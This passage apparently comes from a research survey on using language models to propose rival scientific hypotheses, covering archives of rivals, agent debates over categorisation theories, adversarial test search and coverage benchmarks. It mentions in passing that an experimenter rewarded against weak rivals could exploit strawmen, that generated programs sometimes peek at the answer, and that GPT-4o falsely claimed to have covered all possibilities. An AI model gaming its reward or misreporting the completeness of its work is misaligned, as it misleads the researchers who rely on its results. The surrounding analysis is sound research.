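A strawman can occupy a cell in the archive because the search has found nothing better for it, so the program has to check that a rival is admissible before adding it. Even with that check, rewarding the experimenter for its average gain over the archive would partly reopen the strawman loophole. The average over the four filled cells is about 0.13 bits, and another weak rival in an empty cell would raise it. The gain against the strongest rival is only 0.01 bits, and adding weak rivals can't change it.

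### Keeping past opponents

*League training* saves old opponents instead of sorting them into niches. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against frozen copies of earlier players as well as current ones, so a player that forgot how to beat an old strategy kept losing to it. Saving old opponents is a natural way to break the cycle in which the experimenter and the rival generator keep switching between the same two tests and two rivals.

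Within a single investigation, accumulated data may be enough to prevent cycling. In that example, the generator could return to phosphorus after a test had ruled it out only because the game kept no record of results. Bongard and Lipson argue that their algorithm avoids cycling because every model must explain all the data so far, and the hidden system doesn't change. A refuted rival therefore can't come back unless someone revises it to fit the data.

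Training covers many investigations, though, and a generator can still cycle through the same habits from one to the next. A league of saved earlier generators would help, but it could easily contain 20 generators that all blame a missing nutrient. An archive with a cell for disease explanations would keep a different kind of rival available. The two could be used together, with the league preserving old strategies for finding rivals and the archive preserving the rivals themselves.

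In both cases, scores go out of date. A rival that is close to the favourite under one test may be far from it under another, so changing the test means scoring the whole archive again. *DEI* (2026) deals with a similar problem among small programs that compete for control of a computer's memory. It sorts the programs by how much of the memory they touch and by the product of their length and lifespan. Because the score used to fill the archive changes during the search, the paper measures final quality against a fixed, held-out set of human-written programs. For a rival generator, the equivalent would be a set of solved scientific problems kept out of training.

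### Uses with language models

Several recent systems use a language model to make the alterations. *GAE* (2026) describes one of them, OpenEvolve, and builds on it for scientific discovery. OpenEvolve gives the model a parent program and some of the best programs found so far, and the model writes a modified version. OpenEvolve keeps the best program in each cell of a grid. It also runs several populations, called islands, and occasionally moves programs between them.

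*DéjàQ* (2026) is closer to training one model against another. It uses MAP-Elites to evolve training questions for a language model, aiming for ones that are challenging but solvable. Requiring questions to be solvable guards against disengagement, much as the test bank does.

The most direct evidence on hypotheses comes from Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*. They found that ordinary evolutionary search with a language model gradually loses variety because it keeps selecting the top scorers. Their system, EvoDiverse, runs a "cold" population with strict selection and a "hot" one with lenient selection, and occasionally proposes swapping a candidate from each. It always makes the swap if the hot candidate is better. Otherwise, the probability of a swap falls as the gap between the two candidates grows. Good discoveries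 can therefore reach the cold population without strong candidates filling the hot one.

One task was to write a program that packs 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method could evaluate 1,000 programs.

| Method | Best sum of radii | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations, frequent exchange | 2.425 | 0.48 |
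| Two isolated populations | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

Isolation, the device Bongard and Lipson relied on, preserved variety but gave the worst solution. Frequent exchange made the two populations nearly identical.

The advantage was less clear on other tasks. In a search for drug-like molecules, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 distinct candidates for one protein target, compared with about 50 for a standard method. But on another target, two isolated populations had a higher average score among their ten best molecules than EvoDiverse did (0.85 against 0.82). The task most like proposing rival explanations was finding equations to fit scientific data. On the physics problems, EvoDiverse's best accuracy score was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for the better of two alternatives, but the diversity measure rose only from 0.294 to 0.305. Greater diversity may therefore explain little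 of the improvement in accuracy.

None of these systems archives rivals to a favoured hypothesis and then uses them to train an experimenter.

### What an archive costs

Somebody has to define the niches. If the listed mechanisms are nutrients, water and disease, an explanation based on cold air coming through a gap in the fence fits none of them. An "other" niche would admit it, but there it would compete with every other unexpected idea. An experimenter that controlled the niches could leave out inconvenient ones, just as it could leave out a rival hypothesis.

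A language model can help choose the features. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the system tries three candidate ways of scoring in a short training run and keeps the one that produces the most successes. This is easy with robots because a program can check whether the arm picked up the object, but we have no such quick check for whether a set of scientific categories is good.

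More features also mean many more cells. The seedling archive has six cells, and four more features with five levels each would bring it to 3,750. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses complexity as a feature, 30 candidates typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so at least half of them entered an empty cell without having to beat another candidate. That preserves variety, but it is weak evidence that each entry is the strongest of its kind.

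Adding entries to an archive doesn't necessarily make it more diverse. *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, asks a language model whether each new entry is different enough from its nearest neighbours. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average difference in meaning between entries barely changed after about 100 evaluations. According to the paper, this was probably because new entries were distinct but fell within the range the archive already covered. A model that proposes rival hypotheses could similarly add distinct ones without widening the range, for example by listing one trace element after another.

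The computing time for the estimation-exploration algorithm grows with the square of the number of tests, because every model in every generation has to predict every past result. With 200 models, 50 generations and 200 tests, the algorithm needs about 201 million predictions. A small simulated machine makes each one almost instantly. If a language model needed one second to work out what a hypothesis written in words predicts, the same search would take one copy of it more than six years.

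An archive of rivals could be much smaller. Fifteen rivals and 100 possible tests require 1,500 predictions a round, and the program can store them for reuse. But a language model's estimates vary between attempts, so a rival may win its cell by luck. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes a version of MAP-Elites that periodically removes entries and rescores them, which adds computation. For a small project, it may be more practical to skip the evolution and ask for one rival in each category.

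## Simulations in which language-model agents defend competing theories

Working out what a hypothesis predicts takes little work once it is written as a program, and language models can now write that program. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) presents a system in which language-model agents defend competing theories, turn them into programs and propose experiments to decide between them. The name comes from adversarial collaboration, in which human scientists who disagree design a test together.

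### Three theories of categorisation

The theories concern how people learn to sort objects into categories, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms.

- The *Generalized Context Model* (GCM) holds that people remember individual examples and tend to put a new object in the category whose examples it most resembles.
- *SUSTAIN* holds that people group similar objects into clusters and start a new cluster when an object surprises them.
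- *RULEX*, which Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed, holds that people form simple logical rules and memorise occasional exceptions.

The system works in a loop:

1. Each agent registers its theory. A program writer called GeCCo, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, writes one or more programs for it.
2. The system compares the programs' predictions and summarises where they differ.
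3. The agents use this summary to propose experiments, and the system discards any that are malformed.
4. The system picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain about which theory is true.
5. It records every theory's predictions. A hidden program based on one of the three theories then generates the responses that human participants would normally give.
6. The system updates its belief in each theory. The agents interpret the result, criticise each other's theories and may revise their own parameters and supporting assumptions before the loop returns to step 2.

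The paper describes no penalty for revising a theory after a result, so patching is still cheap.

The agents in this loop defend their theories because they are prompted to, and no training takes place. Each looks for experiments that sharply separate its own theory from the others, which is the experimenter's job in the two-model scheme. Weak rivals would make that job easier, and no agent is rewarded for finding the strongest rival.

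### Recovery at different noise levels

Chandramouli and colleagues ran a separate simulation with each theory as the true one, at four levels of noise. They set the noise with a *lapse rate*, the probability that a response is random, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. With two categories, half of the random responses match the original answer by chance, so a lapse rate of 0.1 changes only about 5% of responses.

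| True theory | No random responses | With random responses |
|---|---|---|
| GCM | Always recovered | Always recovered, even at 40% |
| SUSTAIN | Always recovered | Usually recovered, except at 40% |
| RULEX | Always recovered | Recovery fell quickly and failed above 10% |

The paper also reports the true theory's lead over its main competitor. When RULEX was the true theory, this lead shrank rapidly and became negative at higher noise levels, which means the system ranked a false theory above RULEX rather than merely being uncertain.

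### A badly written rival looks like a refuted one

Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is biased towards programs in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes how GeCCo gives a language model a description of the task, some participants' responses and a code template, from which the model writes three candidate programs. A standard routine fits each program's parameters to other participants' data and scores the fit, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The best program so far goes into the next prompt, and the process runs for ten rounds. GeCCo selects programs by how well they fit the data, which doesn't guarantee that they represent a given theory well.

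A small flaw in a program can make a true theory lose. Suppose people do follow a rule, and the RULEX program gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.99 on every trial, which allows for almost no slips. A vaguer GCM program gives the same answer a probability of 0.8. Each time someone follows the rule, RULEX gains log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.8), or 0.31 bits, over GCM. Each time someone doesn't, RULEX loses log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.01), or 4.32 bits.

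If 10% of responses are random, 5% go against the rule, and RULEX still gains an average of 0.08 bits per response. If 20% are random, RULEX loses an average of 0.16 bits per response, so collecting more data makes the true theory look worse. Rewriting the RULEX program to assume that 20% of responses are random would restore its lead, by about 0.05 bits. The paper doesn't identify a specific fault in its RULEX programs, so this is only an illustration of how they could have failed.

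The researchers knew the verdict was wrong because they had generated the data from RULEX. In a real study, the same numbers would look like an ordinary refutation. A badly written rival is an unintentional strawman, so beating it gives false assurance.

RULEX may have lost for reasons besides bad code. Nosofsky and Johansen note that exemplar models, the family that includes GCM, account very well for several findings that had seemed to show people learning rules. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* compared RULEX with another exemplar model. Both predicted participants' average responses extremely well, and their failures appeared only in individual participants' response patterns. If the simulation compared theories on average responses to each item, it discarded some of the best evidence for distinguishing RULEX from GCM.

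This overlap could explain why RULEX's lead shrank, but it explains less well why RULEX fell behind. A correctly written version of the true theory shouldn't fall behind on average, however similar its rival is, unless the scoring penalises its complexity. I would look first at the programs and the scoring. One control is to repeat the simulation with a RULEX program written by specialists, since the framework accepts handwritten models. If RULEX then stays ahead despite the noise, the problem was probably GeCCo.

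GeCCo can write faulty programs. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran it five times on each of three tasks involving planning, learning and memory. On every task, only three of the five final programs passed basic validity checks. Of those that failed, some used a participant's actual choice to predict that same choice, and others calculated the likelihood of the data incorrectly.

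Errors like these can help a program, because a program that looks up the answer will predict it very well. So bad code can make a false theory win as well as make a true one lose. Kwon and colleagues used an older and weaker language model than Claude Sonnet 4, so their error rate may not apply to the categorisation study.

Their own system, DisCo, limits the damage by having the language model write only the choice probabilities and a fixed routine do the scoring. A validator also scrambles later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. All 15 of DisCo's final programs passed the checks.

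The ranking of even valid programs can depend on the scoring procedure, so a rival can lose for reasons unrelated to its theory. On the memory task, Kwon and colleagues first fitted the programs to half of each participant's responses and scored them on the other half. GeCCo's programs did far worse than DisCo's, averaging 838 against 56 (lower is better). When the researchers fitted and scored the programs on all the responses, GeCCo's did better, at 77 against 90.

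Validity checks catch cheating, but they don't catch a program that follows the rules but implements its theory badly. A qualifying round might help. Before entering the contest, a RULEX program would have to reproduce the individual patterns that RULEX is known to predict. In the two-model scheme, the experimenter also shouldn't write the rival's program, because it would benefit from writing a weak one.

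### Unfamiliar strategies and real participants

When a simulation has a known answer, researchers can measure how often a system reaches the wrong verdict, which they usually can't do in a real study. But the categorisation simulation was easier than real research. One of the competing theories was always true, and all three were well known, so they were probably in Claude Sonnet 4's training data. Real participants also get tired, change strategies and make mistakes that aren't purely random.

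In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these limits with a system called AutoCog. Participants in its experiments choose the better of two products using ratings from experts who differ in reliability. AutoCog starts with two theories, and in the simulations neither was the true one.

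Two agents each propose an experiment and a measure on which their own theory should do better. The program simulates both theories and checks for a clear difference between them with 25 participants per experiment. After collecting the data, it revises or replaces the weaker theory, choosing the new version whose predictions most closely match all the results so far.

The check for a clear difference is easier to pass when one theory is a strawman. Replacing the losing theory counteracts this, because the opposition should improve over time. But AutoCog selects new theories for how well they fit the data, not for how hard they are to distinguish from the leading theory. It also prompts a fixed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training any model.

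To measure recovery, Jagadish and colleagues compared how often each theory and the true strategy would choose a given product. Without noise, the mean squared error was 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.013 for AutoCog's final theories. The final theories' error hardly changed when half the responses were random (0.011), but rose to 0.029 when three-quarters were.

Theories that predicted the right choices didn't always have the right mechanism. A language model rated how similar each final theory's decision rule was to the true one, where 1 meant the same rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 without noise, and fell to 0.60 and 0.53 at the two noise levels.

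In five cycles, AutoCog also recovered some strategies that a psychologist would be unlikely to propose, such as alternating between the two options regardless of the ratings. Using a single expert's rating (error 0.14) and following a contrarian rule called "anti-majority" (error 0.21) were harder to recover, and Jagadish and colleagues needed 20 cycles to get theories that behaved similarly. The language model's familiarity with standard theories seems to matter, but enough data can partly overcome it.

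Jagadish and colleagues then ran five cycles of the loop with 250 participants recruited online. In one run, AutoCog produced the theory that an extra rating point matters less when the rating is already high. They registered three predictions from this theory and tested them on new participants.

One prediction was about choices between a product with a one-point advantage low on the scale and a product with a one-point advantage high on it. Participants chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time, whereas a theory that counts every point equally predicts 50%. Their choices also matched the new theory more often than each of three standard theories in cases where the two theories being compared made different predictions. The remaining prediction, that moving the same differences up the scale would reduce the effect, had weaker support. The reduction was about three percentage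 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

This follow-up is good evidence for the theory because it tested new predictions that largely came true. It can't show that AutoCog considered the strongest rival, since nobody knows which theory of these choices is correct. Jagadish and colleagues also acknowledge that the loop never checks whether a program faithfully represents its theory, so a good theory can lose because its program misrepresents it.

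### Scoring several explanations together

*Contrastive Discovery* focuses on how to score evidence when there are several explanations. Many discovery systems score one hypothesis at a time. For example, *AutoDiscovery* (2025) searches datasets for hypotheses whose results surprise a language model. Across 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more such hypotheses than competing methods. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the surprising discoveries also surprised experts in the field.

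Researchers who reject a hypothesis they thought likely may have little idea of what is true instead. Suppose the seedbed is failing because of a lack of nitrogen (60% likely), a lack of phosphorus (20%) or bad drainage (20%). The probability of recovery is 0.9 if the treatment fixes the true cause and 0.1 otherwise.

| Result | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Drainage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 60% | 20% | 20% |
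| Nitrogen alone fails | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Phosphorus alone works | 23% | 69% | 8% |

A system that evaluates only the nitrogen hypothesis ranks the first result higher, because that result lowers the hypothesis's probability more. The second result is more useful to the gardener because it also identifies a likely cause.

*Contrastive Discovery* starts from a question and a set of answers, exactly one of which is true. It scores a result by how the result shifts belief among the answers. In tests across six scientific domains, most of the highly surprising candidates from methods that test one hypothesis at a time did little more than reject that hypothesis. Many of these candidates did resolve a question once the system scored them against alternatives.

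The weak point is that the list must be exhaustive. If nobody lists phosphorus in the seedling example, nitrogen starts at 75% and drainage at 25%. When nitrogen alone fails, drainage rises to 75%, although no one has tested the drainage and the real problem may be phosphorus. Adding an "anything else" option would make the list technically exhaustive, but that option gives no definite prediction for the program to score.

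*Contrastive Discovery* scores explanations but does not reward a separate model for finding missing ones. A model trained to propose rival hypotheses could supply better explanations to score, and the scores would reward that model for more than refuting the favoured hypothesis.

### An adversary that searches for tests

*DASES*, which Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Abyss Stare Back*, introduced, does have an opponent whose job is to make a candidate fail. But this opponent searches for difficult tests, whereas a rival generator searches for alternative explanations. The objective is

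best candidate = the h that maximises [ min over allowed e of U(h, e) ]

where h is a candidate, e is a test environment and U is how well h performs in e. This is another max-min objective, with the environment in the place that T-optimality gives to the best-fitting rival.

An agent called the Innovator proposes a candidate. The Abyss Falsifier studies it and builds environments meant to break it. A Mechanistic Causal Extractor then explains the failure and suggests the smallest correction. Li and colleagues do not report training the Falsifier, which adapts by using information about the current candidate and earlier failures.

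To stop the Falsifier from winning by making the task impossible, DASES accepts an environment only if

Valid(e; I, C) = 1

where I is the purpose of the task and C is a list of constraints. In the experiment, the task was to classify images by the shape in the foreground. Putting a circle on a background that usually goes with squares is legitimate, because the correct answer is still "circle". Blurring the circle until no person could recognise it is not. Like the rule that a rival must fit the existing data, this makes a win mean something, but someone has to write the constraints well.

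The candidates were loss functions, formulas that measure a classifier's errors during training. The Innovator could change only this function, and the program checked that the protected code was unchanged. In the training and validation images, each shape usually appeared with its own kind of background, so a classifier could score well without learning much about shapes.

The Falsifier began by switching the backgrounds. It then made the shapes harder to recognise by lowering the contrast or drawing only outlines, and finally it combined several difficulties in one image. *Cross-entropy* is a standard loss function, *L2* adds a penalty for large weights, and *FNG-CE*, the eventual winner, adds penalties on the size and redundancy of the classifier's internal features.

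| Loss function | Accuracy on ordinary validation images | Accuracy on the Falsifier's tests so far | Accuracy after it adds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| Cross-entropy with L2 | 94.6% | 46.3% | 36.5% |
| FNG-CE | 93.8% | 54.4% | 54.3% |

Ordinary validation would have selected cross-entropy with L2, while the Falsifier's tests favoured FNG-CE. FNG-CE still misclassified almost half of the difficult images, and it "survived" only in the sense that its errors stayed within limits the designers had set in advance. These figures are weak evidence because the paper's caption calls them a "predicted" trajectory, although the text discusses them as results.

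Li and colleagues next tested the three loss functions on standard image datasets, using two sizes of classifier. FNG-CE beat plain cross-entropy in all 13 comparisons. But 12 of the gains were below one percentage point, and the experiments used a single random seed by default, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

These comparisons also give a reason to doubt that the Falsifier's rankings predict which loss function will do better outside its artificial, adversarial tests. In the second round of those tests, cross-entropy with L2 scored 46.3% against 31.6% for plain cross-entropy. On the standard image collections, plain cross-entropy did better in 12 of the 13 comparisons.

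The search stopped when the Falsifier could no longer find an environment that made FNG-CE exceed the limits. Li and colleagues caution that a stronger falsifier might still find one.

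## Benchmarks: do models find the strongest available rivals?

When a model finds no serious rival to a hypothesis, either the hypothesis is good or the search was poor. To tell which, researchers need to measure how well the model searches. They can check whether the rivals it proposes fit the data, how many different ones it finds, and whether the strongest is among them. Most benchmarks measure the first two, and a model can do well on both while missing the strongest rival.

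Suppose the six rivals from the seedling archive example are the only admissible ones, and the test is again the general-purpose fertiliser. The strongest rival is a shortage of both phosphorus and potassium, which is 0.01 bits from the favourite. Two generators make six proposals each.

| Generator | Proposals | Fit the data | Share of the six found | Expected gain against its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
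| A | Potassium, infection, drying soil, drainage and two repeats | 100% | 67% | 0.09 bits |
| B | Phosphorus and potassium together, six times | 100% | 17% | 0.01 bits |

Generator A finds four times as many rivals, but an experimenter who relies on A's list will think the test is worth at least 0.09 bits, nine times its true worst-case value.

### Puzzles with a complete answer key

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured fit and number with puzzles small enough for a program to list every admissible hypothesis. The puzzles come from three domains:

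- *Causal graphs.* An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Disturbing a variable changes everything downstream of it. The model sees which variables changed and proposes a set of arrows.
- *3D structures.* The model sees from above which cells of a grid contain blocks, and proposes how high each stack is. With three occupied cells and stacks of up to three blocks, 27 structures fit.
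- *Boolean rules.* Each parent has or lacks a trait. The model proposes a logical formula, such as "mother and not father", that gives the offspring's trait in the observed cases.

Suppose that disturbing A changes both B and C. Five causal graphs fit this result. If disturbing B also changes C, only two remain: the chain A→B→C, and the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C.

The model makes as many proposals as there are admissible hypotheses. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the data. *Uniqueness* is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, whether or not they fit. *Recovery*, the benchmark's measure of coverage, is the number of different valid proposals divided by the number of admissible hypotheses.

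On causal graphs with six variables, the three strongest models recovered at least 99% of the answers. Chen and colleagues then gave them a causal task with 160 admissible graphs and a 3D task with 125 admissible structures. Every proposal on these larger tasks was valid, but many were repeats. The table also gives results for the hardest Boolean setting, where validity fell too.

| Model and release date | Causal recovery | 3D recovery | Boolean validity | Boolean recovery |
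|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.2% | 75.2% | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 72.4% | 64.8% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 (July 2025) | 57.7% | 79.2% | 40.6% | 36.5% |

A generator that picked at random from the 160 graphs, with no memory of its earlier picks, would recover 63% of them on average. On the causal task, GPT-5 and Gemini did only a little better than that and Grok-4 did worse, even though the models apparently could see their earlier proposals, which should have helped them avoid repeats. The paper describes the draws as independent, but its procedure adds previous proposals to the prompt, and GPT-5 and Gemini scored above 63%, the highest average a generator without memory could reach.

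A model can make mostly valid proposals and still miss most of the formulas. In the hardest Boolean setting, proposals from the older GPT-4o (May 2024) were valid more often than GPT-5's (68.1%), but it recovered only 14.1% of the formulas because it kept repeating proposals. No model recovered any formula with four or five logical operators.

That last result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the formulas make identical predictions. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so only 16 rules differ in their predictions, and one observation cuts these to eight. Chen and colleagues count 40 admissible formulas in a problem with one observation because their program merges only simple rewordings, such as "A and B" with "B and A". At least 32 of the 40 must therefore duplicate another formula's predictions on every possible test, which would make them mimics in the two-model contest.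 The extra arrow in the causal example is similar, since no disturbance could reveal a difference. So a generator earns a high recovery score partly by listing rivals that no experiment in the puzzle could separate.

On the 40-formula problem, Gemini found 23 formulas, Grok-4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that it was stopping because it had covered all the possibilities. An experimenter who accepted that claim would wrongly think the search was complete, so the generator should not decide when to stop.

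Chen and colleagues also tried real data on six yeast genes, which record whether cells survive the loss of each gene and of seven pairs of genes. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every logical rule that fits the data, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 85.7%, and the other three models recovered none. The test was small, and a score of 85.7%, or six sevenths, suggests a list of only seven rules, although the paper's introduction mentions more than 100. One pair of genes whose joint loss kills the cell ruled out more rules than any other pair, which shows how much the choice of experiment matters.

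### Why more sampling may not help

Chen and colleagues give a simple bound on how many rivals a memoryless generator will find. Suppose K common rivals hold a share α of the generator's probability, and it makes N independent draws. Then:

average number of different rivals ≤ K + N(1 − α)

For example, suppose 100 rivals are admissible and the generator puts 95% of its probability on five of them. Each draw has a 5% chance of landing on one of the other 95, so 100 draws find at most five of those on average. Including the five common rivals, the generator finds at most ten of the 100 on average, even though every draw fits the data.

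If the 95 uncommon rivals are equally likely, each has about a 0.05% chance of appearing in a single draw and about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. An even chance of seeing a particular one takes about 1,300 draws, and a 95% chance takes about 5,700. In 100 draws, the generator will almost certainly find the strongest rival if it is among the common five, despite the poor coverage, but will usually miss it if it is among the other 95.

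Tripling the draws in this example raises the limit only from 10 rivals to 20, and the chance of seeing a particular uncommon rival to about 15%. When Chen and colleagues tripled the budget in the hardest Boolean setting, recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. More independent draws from a fixed distribution can't reduce average recovery, so the declines must come from chance or from the growing list of earlier proposals in the prompt. Making the sampling more random didn't consistently help either.

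A stopping rule can fail for the same reason. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) samples hypotheses from a small model, groups them by type of mechanism and stops when the distribution settles. In the example above, the shares of the five common rivals would look fairly stable after 100 draws, even though about 90 rivals would still be unseen. Careful selection from the samples can't make up for rivals missing from them. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) shows that the coverage anyone can guarantee depends on how often the sampled answers include an acceptable one.

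*Complexity-stratified decoding* asks the model for formulas with exactly one operator, then exactly two, and so on. This raised overall recovery for four of the seven models, by up to 9.0 percentage points, and Grok-4 went from recovering none of the complex formulas to recovering 17.2% of them. But overall recovery fell by 7.7 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for Gemini and 19.2 for DeepSeek-R1. The method also divided its budget according to how many correct answers each level contained, which nobody would know in real research.

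Asking a model for varied hypotheses can reduce how much they cover together. In a pilot for *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), which matches facts to categories, a prompt for diversity made the hypotheses more distinct but lowered their total coverage, because the individual hypotheses were worse.

The models tested in HypoSpace are now more than a year old, and there seem to be no public results for the leading models of late 2026. Newer results come from small open models trained on the puzzles. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the model recovered only 9% of the 3D structures. When they had the model check each answer and gave larger rewards for rare answers that passed, recovery rose to 57%. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*,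 Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) used a similar bonus for rare correct answers and raised recovery on causal graphs from 16% to 44%. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from mode collapse in training and can be fixed.

### A rival that models rarely propose

A *null hypothesis* is a claim that there is no effect. It is often a strawman, but it can also be the strongest rival. If warmer weather would have revived the seedlings anyway, a fertiliser test without an untreated bed will always seem to support the nitrogen hypothesis.

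In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses from 26 language models with those in scientists' preprints. Another model extracted each preprint's background and central puzzle, and the 26 models each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. A classifier then looked for *substantive* nulls, in which the researcher predicts that an effect is absent.

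Authors proposed such a null in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so at least once, but less often than authors did, even when given the paper's introduction. Research agents with web search also rarely proposed a null. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this tendency from published science, which favours positive findings.

In 90.6% of the papers whose authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the 26 models proposed one. But even if every model had proposed nulls at the authors' 0.8% rate, distributed at random, no model would have proposed one in about 81% of these papers. The authors also had experience and preliminary results that the models lacked. The prompts asked for hypotheses rather than rivals to a stated favourite, so a rival generator told to consider "no effect" might do much better. I would include that instruction in any version of the contest.

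The same study shows why a varied set of hypotheses may not include the strongest rivals. Hypotheses from models without explicit reasoning clustered together, while those from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors' by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. However, the reasoning models still proposed fewer null hypotheses than the authors did.

### Turning explanations into predictions

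HypoSpace can check a graph or formula automatically, but scientists usually state explanations in words. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark that scores written explanations. Its 300 tasks are built from mechanisms in published papers. For each task, a program applies a mechanism to the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset to generate results. An agent analyses some of these results and writes an explanation.

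A separate language model, the interpreter, then reads only that explanation and predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same between pairs of conditions the agent hasn't seen. The main score is the share of correct predictions. As controls, Xie and colleagues used an empty explanation and a shuffled one whose content doesn't match the task. They also scored the true mechanism, once in words and once with its equations.

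| Explanation given to the interpreter | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's explanation | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Shuffled | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Empty | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The scores for the true mechanism show that the interpreter can use a good explanation. The shuffled control shows that a score near 40% needn't reflect any understanding of the task. On the hard tasks, every agent built on a model other than GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the shuffled control.

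Those scores are low partly because the agents produced no valid output for some tasks (between 11 and 86 of the 300, depending on the agent), and these tasks received the empty explanation's score. The agents also did much better than the shuffled control on a second measure, which is based on the probability given to the correct answer. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's penalty was 1.88, compared with 3.15 for the shuffled control (lower is better). The control's penalty was higher because a mismatched explanation often makes the interpreter confidently wrong.

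Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant evidence. Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions. The summaries added no new data, but both agents improved by 10 percentage points on a sample of 40 tasks.

MechHypoBench scores one explanation against the truth and doesn't require models to propose rivals, but its method could measure a rival's strength. The interpreter would predict each test result from the favoured hypothesis and from the rival, and a program would compare the two sets of predictions. The benchmark's controls could also be used here. If a rival taken from another problem scores as well as the generator's rival, the score isn't measuring anything about the hypothesis in question.

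### Measuring strength directly

One simple measure of a generator's failure is its *strength gap* on a chosen test:

strength gap = smallest expected gain against any rival it proposed − smallest expected gain against any admissible rival

In the opening example, generator A has a gap of 0.08 bits and generator B has none. Finding the second term is the hard part of the calculation, which must leave out mimics because they would always make that term zero.

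Some benchmarks avoid the calculation by having a judge compare hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026), for instance, ranks models' hypotheses on 988 cases through pairwise comparisons. Such rankings deserve caution if the judge is a language model. Bao and colleagues found that the correlation between model judges' and experts' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability never exceeded 0.35, and that the judges' choices between two hypotheses changed when the question was worded differently but meant the same thing.

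#### Exact search in small worlds

When there are few enough possible hypotheses, a program can find the strongest rival by checking them all. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) builds invented languages from eight binary features, which gives 256 possible languages. In one example, a published rule cuts these to 128, and three dictionary entries leave 16. In all 16, "helu" means fox, so a question about that word has a definite answer. But eight of them put the subject first and the other eight put the verb first, so the correct response to a question about word order is that the evidence doesn't settle it.

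Noticing that a rival survives is easier than finding the strongest one, but the models still struggled with it. The models with up to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, gave an answer about equally often whether or not the evidence determined one. A model with 235 billion parameters, allowed to reason in writing, scored 67%, while declining every question would have scored 50%. It got all eight linked questions right in only 11 of 192 groups. None of these was a leading model in late 2026. An agent that could run code could list the surviving languages and get every answer right, but it couldn't use code to list every explanation for a failing seedbed.

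#### Planted rivals

Researchers can also hide a true explanation and check whether the generator proposes it. This works in larger worlds because it requires only one known answer. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* includes part of this experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 11 kinds of equation from ten observations, and the researchers added the true one. The model then saw ten more observations and had to pick from the 12.

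The model picked the true equation 79.3% of the time, and a Bayesian calculation on the same data did so 84.8% of the time. Results varied widely by benchmark. The model scored 18.5% and the calculation 63.0% on a benchmark of noisy ecological and statistical processes, but the model did better on a benchmark of altered physical laws, with 90.0% against 78.6%. Because the researchers supplied the true equation, these figures show how well the model recognizes it but not whether the model would have proposed it.

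Scoring a planted rival also needs care. The paper distinguishes recovering the exact equation from proposing a broader family that contains it, as the family of quadratics contains every straight line. On the altered physical laws, LLM-AutoSciLab often chose a family that contained the true law but never chose the exact law. Counting such a family as a success would reward a rival generator for being vague, which the contest is supposed to discourage.

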